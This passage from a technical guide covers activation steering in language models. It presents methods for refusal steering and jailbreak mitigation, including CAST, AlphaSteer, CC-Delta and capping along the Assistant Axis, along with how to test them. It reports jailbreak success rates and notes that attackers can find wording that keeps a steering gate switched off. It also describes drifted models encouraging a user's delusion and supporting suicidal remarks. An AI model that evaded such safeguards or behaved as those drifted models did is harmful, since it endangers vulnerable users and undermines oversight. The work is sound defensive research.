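There is no linear term in $a$ because training has brought the loss to a minimum, where a small step in either direction hardly changes it. Doubling a small steering strength therefore roughly quadruples the increase in loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this U-shaped relationship between strength and loss in all the models they tested.

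They suggest choosing the strength in two stages. The developer first finds the highest strength at which the text has not clearly broken down. Below that limit, the developer picks the strength that brings out the behaviour most while keeping the loss within a fixed budget. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) automates a similar rule. From a list of candidate strengths $\mathcal{A}$, its software takes the largest that keeps the next-token probabilities close to those without steering:

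$$a^* = \max\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_a) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $P$ and $P_a$ are the probabilities without and with steering, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the developer will accept. This rule adapts the strength to each text, which helps because a fixed strength will be too weak for some requests and too strong for others. The rule limits only how much the vector changes the probabilities, so the developer still has to check that the change is the intended one.

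A developer should test a steering vector at every strength the operator may use, because a higher strength does not always give more of the same behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

The test set-up in *From Behavior to Mechanism* is a good template for such checks. It used 50 items to build the vector and another 50 to test it. The model always chose its most probable next token, so differences between answers came from the steering strength rather than chance. A run at strength zero served as a control to reveal any change caused by the software itself.

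### Other sources of directions

Writing hundreds of examples for each behaviour is slow, so researchers have automated the work or looked for other ways to find directions. To build persona vectors, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the contrasting prompts for a character trait. Taimeskhanov and colleagues followed this approach for their 12 concepts. They told a model to write text that showed the trait, collected 500 responses of 300 tokens and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response. For comparison, they used either 500 responses showing the opposite trait or 500 samples of text written from an empty prompt. Generating the 300,000 tokens for both groups takes little compute with a small model. The quality of the vector depends on whether the generated text shows the trait.

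A developer can also train the vector directly by gradient descent, much as Chen and colleagues trained DefensiveTokens. Hewitt argues that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and harm text quality less. Training requires target answers, and computing gradients through the model takes extra memory and time.

Another source is a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied MANCELLE-3B's features. The software encodes an activation as a list of features $z$, changes some of them by $a\,w$, and decodes the result. *Multilingual Steering by Design* also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce:

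$$h' = \text{Dec}(z + a\,w) + \big(h - \text{Dec}(z)\big)$$

If the decoder is linear, with matrix $D$, this reduces to $h' = h + a\,Dw$, which is ordinary steering with a direction taken from the autoencoder.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with such features in 2024, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) investigated them as a way to steer refusal. Each feature comes with a readable description, and nobody has to label examples. But someone has to train an autoencoder for the model, and the descriptions can mislead. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presents ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering, and that a written prompt worked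 much better than either autoencoders or light fine-tuning. Developers should therefore compare any steering vector with a plain instruction before doing further work on it.

The newest alternative needs no training at all. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_n$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a number $m_n$ that depends on the input:

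$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_n m_n(x)\, w_n$$

Every neuron thus already contains a potential steering vector, $w_n$, which the operator's software can add at whatever strength the operator sets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, tested this in open models and found that it steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap selected the neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions of the neuron, and a list of the words its output makes more likely.

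Researchers long avoided single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated inputs. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Two other groups reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons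 as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions can capture what neurons do.

Searching for a useful vector takes the most work. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, records what happened when its makers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model who it was. The software began with a push 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer and, if the reply was incoherent, reduced it in steps to as little as 0.5 times. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it claim to be a smallpox virus. These results come from a single question, and about a third of the replies under strong pushes changed when the only difference was how the software grouped the requests.

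*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) computes a vector from a few words that name the concept, to avoid needing examples or a search. The method uses a published tool that links a model's activations to the words the model is likely to say. On a small Qwen model, it worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals. For behaviours that a few words can't express, the vectors were brittle and caused hallucinations. Most safety behaviours probably can't be expressed in a few words either.

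| Source of the direction | What the developer needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Examples of both behaviours | Other differences between the groups enter the vector |
| Persona vector | A description of the trait | Generating and checking hundreds of responses |
| Gradient training | Target answers | More memory and computation |
| Autoencoder feature | An autoencoder for the model | Training it, then finding a feature that steers |
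| Single neuron | The model's weights | Searching hundreds of thousands of neurons |
| Concept words | A tool that links activations to words | Unreliable for complex behaviours |

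## Steering only when it is needed

A steering vector that acts on every input also changes the answers to harmless requests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to everything that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed. All seven of the jailbreak attacks they tried stopped working, but the model also refused 96% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 65%. On Gemma 2 9B, the mathematics score fell from 79% to zero.

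A developer can limit this damage by controlling when the vector acts or by changing what it adds.

### CAST: a condition that switches the vector on

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses two vectors. The condition vector $c$ represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one, and the steering vector $v$ pushes towards refusal. The software adds the steering vector only if the activation is similar enough to the condition vector:

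$$h' = h + g\,a\,v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction measures how closely the two directions line up, from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Suppose $c$ is $(1, 0)$ and the threshold is 0.3. The activation $(3, 4)$ has a similarity of 0.6, so the software steers it. The activation $(0.5, 4)$ has a similarity of 0.12, so the software does not. Once an input meets the condition, the software adds the vector for the rest of the answer. At some layers, harmful requests have the lower similarity, so the software has to steer when the similarity is below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, it steered when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

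To build the condition vector, the researchers used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A program then searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two groups. Most of their experiments took less than an hour to reproduce.

On 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones, steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. On a small Qwen 1.5 model, the rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% for harmless ones. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had much more safety training, refused 88.4% of harmful prompts and 3.0% of harmless ones without steering.

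An operator can join several conditions with "or", for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse every subject except one, which would suit a health assistant. This reversal also worked on subjects that the researchers had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware, and it worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others. Rules that added refusals for some subjects while removing them for others tended to interfere with each other.

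The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca too, so the low over-refusal rates say little about harmless requests of other kinds.

### AlphaSteer: a correction that shrinks on harmless inputs

Sheng and colleagues replaced the threshold with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a different correction for each activation:

$$h' = h + a\,\Delta h$$

They chose the matrix so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. Suppose harmless requests have activations $(2, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, and harmful ones have activations $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$. A matrix that multiplies $r$ by the activation's second number gives the desired result, because that number is 0 for the harmless requests and 1 for the harmful ones. An activation of $(3, 0.5)$ would receive half of $r$, so the correction is gradual, whereas CAST's is all or nothing.

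Real activations have thousands of numbers, and harmless ones use nearly every direction to some extent. The software therefore finds the directions in which harmless activations are smallest and treats them as unused. A matrix $P$ keeps only those directions. The rest of the job is a regression, which fits a second matrix $\tilde\Delta$ to the activations of known harmful prompts, $H_m$:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\; \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert + \alpha \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert, \qquad \Delta = \tilde\Delta P$$

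$R$ contains one copy of the refusal vector for each harmful prompt. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes large values that would fit only the training prompts. The solution has an exact formula, so the developer does not need to train the model or the matrix by gradient descent.

The researchers applied the seven attacks to 100 harmful questions and compared their method with constant steering and with CAST.

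| Model and steering | Attack success rate | Over-refusal on XSTest | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 52.0% | 7.6% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant | 0% | 96.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 19.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 8.8% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 79.4% | 2.8% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constant | 0% | 28.4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAST | 32.7% | 6.4% | 0% |
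| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 4.4% | 95% |

AlphaSteer kept almost all of the protection with very little loss of usefulness. CAST did well on XSTest but failed every mathematics problem, on these two models and on Gemma 2 9B. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to CAST's rule misclassifying mathematics problems as malicious prompts. A developer who measured over-refusal only with XSTest would have missed this failure.

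*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength with one number per token, and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss of performance. An operator can also use the per-token numbers to see which words caused the steering, which is hard to work out from AlphaSteer's matrix. These comparisons depend on how well each team set up the other's method, so an operator choosing between them should test both on their own traffic.

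### CC-Delta: steering selected features

CC-Delta changes what the vector contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used the features of a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations on the words of harmful requests with and without a jailbreak prompt around them. If a feature changes consistently across many requests, the jailbreak is probably responsible. CC-Delta adds back the average change in the features that pass a statistical test.

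The 25 highest-ranked features in Llama 3.1 8B were all weaker in a jailbreak than in a plain harmful request, so these attacks seem to work largely by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. The features' automatic descriptions were little help in finding them. One concerned free speech, but others concerned musicians and health-conscious drinks. Effective steering usually needed tens to hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier attempts with a handful were disappointing.

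CC-Delta has no gate. Its changes to the features are fixed, so they reduce to one vector that the software adds to every input, including harmless ones. It can do less damage than an ordinary steering vector only because it leaves out features unrelated to jailbreaks. Computing the vector in advance avoids running the autoencoder, which took 13 to 29 times as long per token.

The table shows safety scores out of 100 against 12 kinds of jailbreak, seven of which were not used to build the vector. The numbers in brackets are changes in utility, which is the average of the fluency, instruction-following and knowledge scores. Dense steering uses an ordinary difference of means at the same layer. For CC-Delta and dense steering, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility scores by more than 10 points. The reminder is a written instruction to behave responsibly,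 and the fine-tuning method trains the model to withstand harmful changes to its activations.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 (−3.4) | 60.4 (−3.7) | 60.1 (+0.6) | 91.3 (−8.7) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 (−3.9) | 70.1 (−3.7) | 63.8 (−0.2) | 99.3 (−23.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 (−3.9) | 67.4 (0) | 77.3 (0) | 99.8 (−48.3) |
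| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 (−5.3) | 57.3 (−4.0) | 64.1 (+0.4) | 79.5 (−1.7) |

CC-Delta beat dense steering on every model, though only barely on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, however, the written reminder was safer than CC-Delta and did no damage. On Qwen, fine-tuning was safer and less damaging than CC-Delta, although it used about twice as much training data. Fine-tuning ruined Llama's ability to follow instructions, and developers can't reduce its strength afterwards as they can with a steering vector.

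CC-Delta's advantage over dense steering was larger when another language model revised each attack for up to 20 turns. Without a defence, Llama's safety score against these attacks was only 17.3. When no utility score was allowed to fall by more than 10 points, CC-Delta raised the safety score to 32.0 and dense steering raised it to 18.3. Raising the limit to 25 points left dense steering at 18.3 but brought CC-Delta to 66.7, so good protection against a persistent attacker required a large loss of usefulness.

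### Refusal directions for separate categories

A single refusal vector can't make a model stricter about one kind of request than another. Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, started from a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained to emit a different refusal token for each category of request. They found that this training had also produced a separate direction in the residual stream for each category, and built a steering vector from each. They run a probe on the prompt to determine whether to steer towards refusal or away from it.

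They also trained a single correction that mixes the category directions. They first rescaled the activations so that no direction would dominate just because activations vary more along it. The correction worked on other versions of the same model without further training. Both methods reduced over-refusal and increased refusals of harmful requests.

The probe may account for much of this improvement, because it decides which way to push. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that in models without refusal tokens, the choice of direction mainly changes how the model refuses, such as whether it cites a limit on its abilities. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B. After steering, the model still refused to reveal its system prompt, but in the language it normally uses to refuse harmful content.

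In the same work, removing the autoencoder features aligned with one category's direction mainly reduced refusals in that category. Developers may therefore find it easier to target one category when removing refusals than when adding them. An operator who needs strict rules for one subject should measure refusals in every category after steering, because a vector labeled for that subject may also change refusals in others.

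### Finding the Assistant Axis

Activation capping needs no separate condition because it measures and corrects activations along the same direction. The best-studied example concerns persona drift, in which a chat model trained to play a helpful assistant slips into other characters during a conversation.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has drifted from its normal Assistant persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost, they wrote five system prompts and asked the model the same 240 questions under each. They used a judge model to discard answers that did not show the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as the Assistant. The axis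 $v$ is the mean for the Assistant minus the mean for the roles.

Such a subtraction always produces some direction, so the researchers checked whether this one mattered. In all three models, the role vectors differed mainly along a line with ghosts and bards towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The normal Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, and the line pointed in roughly the same direction as the axis.

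Steering along the axis also changed behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to play a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After they pushed it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character. The model mostly gave a harmless version of the advice instead of refusing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that a compliant persona controls whether two smaller models refuse, which may explain the refusals that did occur.

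To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They drifted when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message strongly predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis.

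Models can still drift while coding, however. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as coding agents in long sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Summarising the conversation to save space did not reliably reset the model. A single insertion of anchoring text largely restored its usual manner, so a developer should compare any cap with this much simpler remedy.

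### Capping activations along the axis

If $v$ has length 1, then $h \cdot v$ is the activation's projection, its component along the axis. Capping replaces each activation with

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; t - h \cdot v)\, v$$

where $t$ is the limit. Despite the name, this cap is a minimum, because higher values are closer to the Assistant. Suppose that $t$ is 5. If the projection is 2, the software adds 3 and raises it to 5. If the projection is 7, then $t - h \cdot v$ is negative, the maximum is 0, and the activation stays as it was. A constant steering vector that added 3 would also raise the second projection, from 7 to 10.

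A developer has to choose the limit and the layers. Lu and colleagues recorded the projections of 912,000 answers, some in the Assistant's voice and some in other roles, and tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. That percentile was close to the average for the Assistant's answers, so the cap probably raises many ordinary activations a little, as well as those that have drifted.

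Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several neighbouring layers at once. The best results came from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with a separate axis for each layer. The software applied the cap at every token.

The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful character. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers picked the best setting by its scores on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts.

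The evidence on drift comes from a few conversations replayed with the same user messages and the cap switched on. In one, a user came to believe that they had awakened Qwen's consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model was more measured and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Llama supported a user's suicidal remarks, but with the cap it recognised them as a sign of serious distress.

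Lu and colleagues did not measure how often capping prevents harm across many drifting conversations. The cap guarantees a minimum projection at the layers where it acts, but not a safe answer. The researchers tested it only on Qwen and Llama, without reasoning, and neither was a frontier model at the time. A developer should test the cap in the software that will run it, because scores were consistently 2–3% lower when the researchers switched to a faster program for running the model.

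### Why a gate inherits blind spots

A gated vector can't help with a harmful request that the gate misses. Suppose that the gate acts on a share $d$ of harmful requests, that the model refuses a share $s$ of those, and that it refuses a share $q$ of the ones the gate misses. The overall refusal rate is

$$ds + (1 - d)\,q$$

If the gate catches 80% of harmful requests and the vector always works, the overall refusal rate is 90% when the model refuses half of the missed requests by itself, but 82% when it refuses only a tenth of them. A stronger steering vector would not raise either figure. The lower figure may be more realistic, because a jailbreak that disguises a request can get past both the gate and the model's own safety training.

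In the AlphaSteer experiments, one role-play attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 75% of the time both with and without CAST. Constant steering stopped it every time, so the gate was probably at fault. A gate spares harmless requests, but it adds a condition that attackers can try to evade by searching for wording that keeps the vector switched off.

The same problem causes false alarms. A gate learns what distinguishes two sets of examples, which may not be harmfulness. In the two-number example for AlphaSteer, the second number separated the groups perfectly, but a new type of harmless request might also have a second number of 1 and so receive the full push towards refusal. CAST's failure on mathematics shows how large such a mistake can be.

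How much a missed harmful request matters depends on what the software does next. If CAST misses one, the model still has its ordinary tendency to refuse. The probe used by Alagharu and colleagues can also steer the model away from refusal, so a harmful request that it scores as harmless may be more likely to get an answer than it would be without steering. An operator can avoid this by letting the probe add refusals but not remove them, though the model will then refuse more harmless requests.

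The cap on the Assistant Axis has a different weakness, because the axis measures character rather than harm. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, the correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation. Practical questions also tend to keep a model close to the Assistant. If someone asks for dangerous instructions in the tone of an ordinary technical question, the projection may stay above the limit, and the cap will do nothing.

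## Testing a steering vector on new inputs

A gate controls when a steering vector is applied, but the vector can still have the wrong effect. It is an average over the developer's examples, and on some inputs adding it moves behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended. To find these anti-steerable inputs, a developer has to test the vector on inputs that weren't used to build it and check each result separately.

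### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests a vector on ten new questions. Each has one answer that shows the desired behaviour, $y^+$, and one that does not, $y^-$. The difference between their logits measures how far the model leans towards the desired answer, and the vector's effect on a question is the change in that difference:

$$m = z(y^+) - z(y^-), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

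In this invented example, the ten effects are 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4, −0.8 and −1.1. The vector had the opposite of the intended effect on three of the ten questions. Neither the mean (0.6) nor the median (0.8) shows this, so a developer who reported only the average would say that the vector works.

An effect of 2.0 multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 7.4, and an effect of −1.1 divides them by 3. If the model would have chosen the desired answer 60% of the time on both questions, steering raises this to 92% on one and lowers it to 33% on the other. Steering more strongly would not solve this problem. If the effects grew in proportion to the strength, doubling it would raise the mean effect to 1.2 but lower the chance of the desired answer on the worst question to 14%.

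The anti-steerable share is the fraction of inputs with a negative effect:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(\Delta m_i < 0)$$

The failure rate here is 30%, but ten questions are far too few to measure it. Three failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 500 questions, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

Counting only how many inputs move in each direction can also mislead. A judge's scores for written answers vary by chance, so a vector that did nothing would seem to move about half the inputs the wrong way. The developer should therefore report how large the effects are and, for written answers, generate several for each input with and without the vector.

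### A test procedure

Before the test, the developer should choose the layer and strength using separate validation examples, then keep both fixed. The table shows what to test next for an example vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a customer-service model.

| Test | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | New questions of the same kind | The vector fits only its own examples |
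| Changed wording | Swapped answer letters, paraphrases, translations | The vector depends on a letter, a phrase or a language |
| Changed system prompt | An instruction to keep customers happy | Another instruction cancels the effect |
| New tasks | Feedback on a user's business plan | The vector works only on short questions |
| Open-ended answers | Full replies, scored for flattery and coherence | Damage that multiple-choice questions miss |
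| Random directions | Arbitrary vectors of the same length | Any push would have had this effect |
| Written instruction | "Tell customers when they are wrong" | A prompt would have done as well |

For each test, the developer should record the effect on every input and report the mean, the worst cases and the share of inputs that are anti-steerable, meaning the vector pushes the model's behavior in the opposite of the intended direction. Breaking the results down by group, such as language or type of task, can show whether failures cluster. A vector that passes these tests may still weaken the model's refusals, so the developer should test refusals separately.

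### How often steering goes the wrong way

Most early work on steering reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitudes. They used 40% of each set to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, which are now old models.

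The researchers measured $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They called the slope steerability, and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable. Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Some sets split into two clusters, one of which responded in the wrong direction, so small variations around zero can't explain the whole result.

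Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced the examples so that the desired answer was equally often "A" or "B", and equally often "Yes" or "No". The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and which one varied between sets. Developers should therefore balance the answers and also report the results for each one separately, since a vector that works only when the desired answer is "Yes" could still have a good average.

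Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts. They added text to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied a vector built under different instructions. To judge how well a vector $v_A$ from setting $A$ transfers to setting $B$, they divided its steerability $s$ by that of a vector built in $B$ itself:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

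A value of 0.6 would mean that the transferred vector has 60% of the effect of one made for the new setting.

The vectors transferred reasonably well, but on average they worked less well than in the original setting. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and changed settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, so behaviours that steered well before tended to steer well afterwards. Rank correlation doesn't measure how much the effect shrank, and it would be perfect even if every vector lost half its effect.

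Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. The relationship was weak, but it is a concern for safety because operators most want a vector to work when the model would otherwise behave differently in the new setting. A short added instruction is also a milder change than a long conversation or a jailbreak.

Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, so the researchers concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Two models are limited evidence for that. Function vectors and task vectors, which also come from a model's activations on example tasks, varied widely in performance across 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Several families showed no improvement, or got worse, even after extensive tuning. An operator who changes the model should therefore repeat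 the tests, even if the new model is similar in size.

### Checking the examples before steering

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why steering works so badly for some behaviours. The researchers used the same Llama 2 model and 36 similar sets of questions, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours, so the invented example above is fairly typical.

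Changing the prompt style did not solve the problem, as the seven styles tested performed similarly. Braun, whose thesis extends this work, reports that even for the six behaviours that steered best, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions, depending on the prompts. More data would not have helped much either, because for most behaviours a vector built from 150 pairs pointed in almost the same direction as one built from 500.

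The better predictors were geometric, and a developer can compute them without steering the model at all. One is how far the pairs agree on a direction. If $d_i$ is the difference in activations for pair $i$, and $v$ is the mean of these differences, a simple measure of disagreement is their average length divided by the length of the mean:

$$M = \frac{\text{mean}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}{\lVert v \rVert} \ge 1$$

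Suppose two pairs have differences of $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their mean is $(3, 0)$ and $M$ is 1.05. Differences of $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ are just as long but mostly cancel, so their mean is only $(1, 0)$ and $M$ is 3.16. In Braun's data, $M$ was around 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst.

The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the desired examples from the undesired ones. The discriminability index $d'$ compares the distance between the two groups, measured along that direction, with the spread inside them:

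$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If the group means are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation in each group is 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 1, and about 31% of each group would fall on the other group's side of the midpoint, assuming both groups are bell-shaped. Adding the steering vector at one fixed strength is then unlikely to suit every input.

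Two other linear classifiers separated the groups almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that difference of means picks the wrong direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points.

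Both predictors are based on correlations found in one old model with one type of question. They also apply to whole behaviours, not individual inputs. Vectors from different prompts tended to succeed on the same behaviours, but often had different effects on the same question. A developer can use the predictors to discard a poor set of examples early, but a vector with good scores still needs the tests.

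### New tasks and written answers

Multiple-choice questions make effects easy to measure, but few users ask them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors on written answers in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built vectors for 36 traits of writing style, such as a formal tone or the use of rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built the vectors and chose their strengths using short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They then applied the vectors to 125 summarising tasks and 100 email-writing tasks.

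A judge model gave each answer to the short questions two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. The researchers chose the layer and strength that produced the highest trait scores while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Even in these favourable conditions, some traits barely appeared and others made the text incoherent. Step-by-step structure, formal tone and capital letters for emphasis worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the worst in both. The researchers suggest that steering works better for traits that shape a whole answer than for traits that matter only in certain places, such as the ends of lines. Refusal also shapes a whole answer, which may partly explain why it is comparatively easy to steer.

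Many vectors had a different effect on the new tasks. The vectors for second-person writing and headers transferred badly in both models, while the one for tweet style became stronger. More traits lost much of their effect in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. The researchers also used a different judge and scale for the new tasks, so the scoring may explain some of the difference. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by using one judge throughout.

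Steering an agent is a larger change still, because an agent works through a task in many steps and reads the output of tools. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that developers almost always choose a steering strength in single-turn chat. As the title suggests, steering can carry over to an agent but with a stronger or weaker effect, so developers should choose the strength again for the agent.

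The tests should also measure what the model does. Kocielnik and colleagues found largely separate directions for what a model says about risk and how it acts. They applied the same steering at the same strength in both cases, so a difference in strength doesn't explain the gap between the two.

### Using several vectors at once

An operator who wants a model to be both cautious and concise might add a steering vector for each trait. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining vectors, using the same short questions as before. The table shows the average score for two traits, how far it fell from the score with one vector at a time, and how coherent the text was.

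| Way of combining | Qwen: trait, fall, coherence | Llama: trait, fall, coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8, 28.5, 36.8 | 56.5, 15.7, 56.0 |
| Add each at a different layer | 49.9, 26.6, 40.5 | 53.0, 18.9, 47.7 |
| Average the scaled vectors | 45.4, 29.9, 47.9 | 52.3, 19.9, 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5, 40.1, 97.0 | 46.2, 25.7, 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4, 20.1, 75.9 | 49.2, 22.7, 87.6 |

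Every method weakened the traits by more than 15 points. Only the equal-length methods kept average coherence above 75 in both models. They rescale each of the $n$ vectors to a length of 1 before averaging:

$$h' = h + a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

The formula also shows why the effect weakens as the number of vectors grows. If the vectors are at right angles, each trait receives a push of only $a/n$, so with four vectors it gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. The total push also shrinks, to $a/\sqrt{n}$, which helps keep the text coherent. On the summaries and emails, most methods no longer produced the traits once there were four vectors. A developer could raise the strength to compensate, but would probably have to find a new value for each number of vectors.

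Steering one behaviour can change others, even when their vectors are independent. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) examines steering for five personality traits in two models with about 8 billion parameters. Steering one trait consistently changed others, even after the researchers had removed the linear overlap between the directions. Forcing the directions to be at right angles could also weaken the steering. An operator who adds a vector therefore needs to retest the behaviours that earlier vectors control.

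Learned tokens may combine better. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes control tokens for individual behaviours and another token that represents combining them, which is trained on pairs of behaviours. On requirements that a program can check, such as length and language, these tokens worked better than activation steering or written instructions. They also worked for combinations absent from training. MOSAIC's tokens failed when Peng and colleagues trained each category alone, so including some combinations in training probably helps.

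### Comparing with random directions and written instructions

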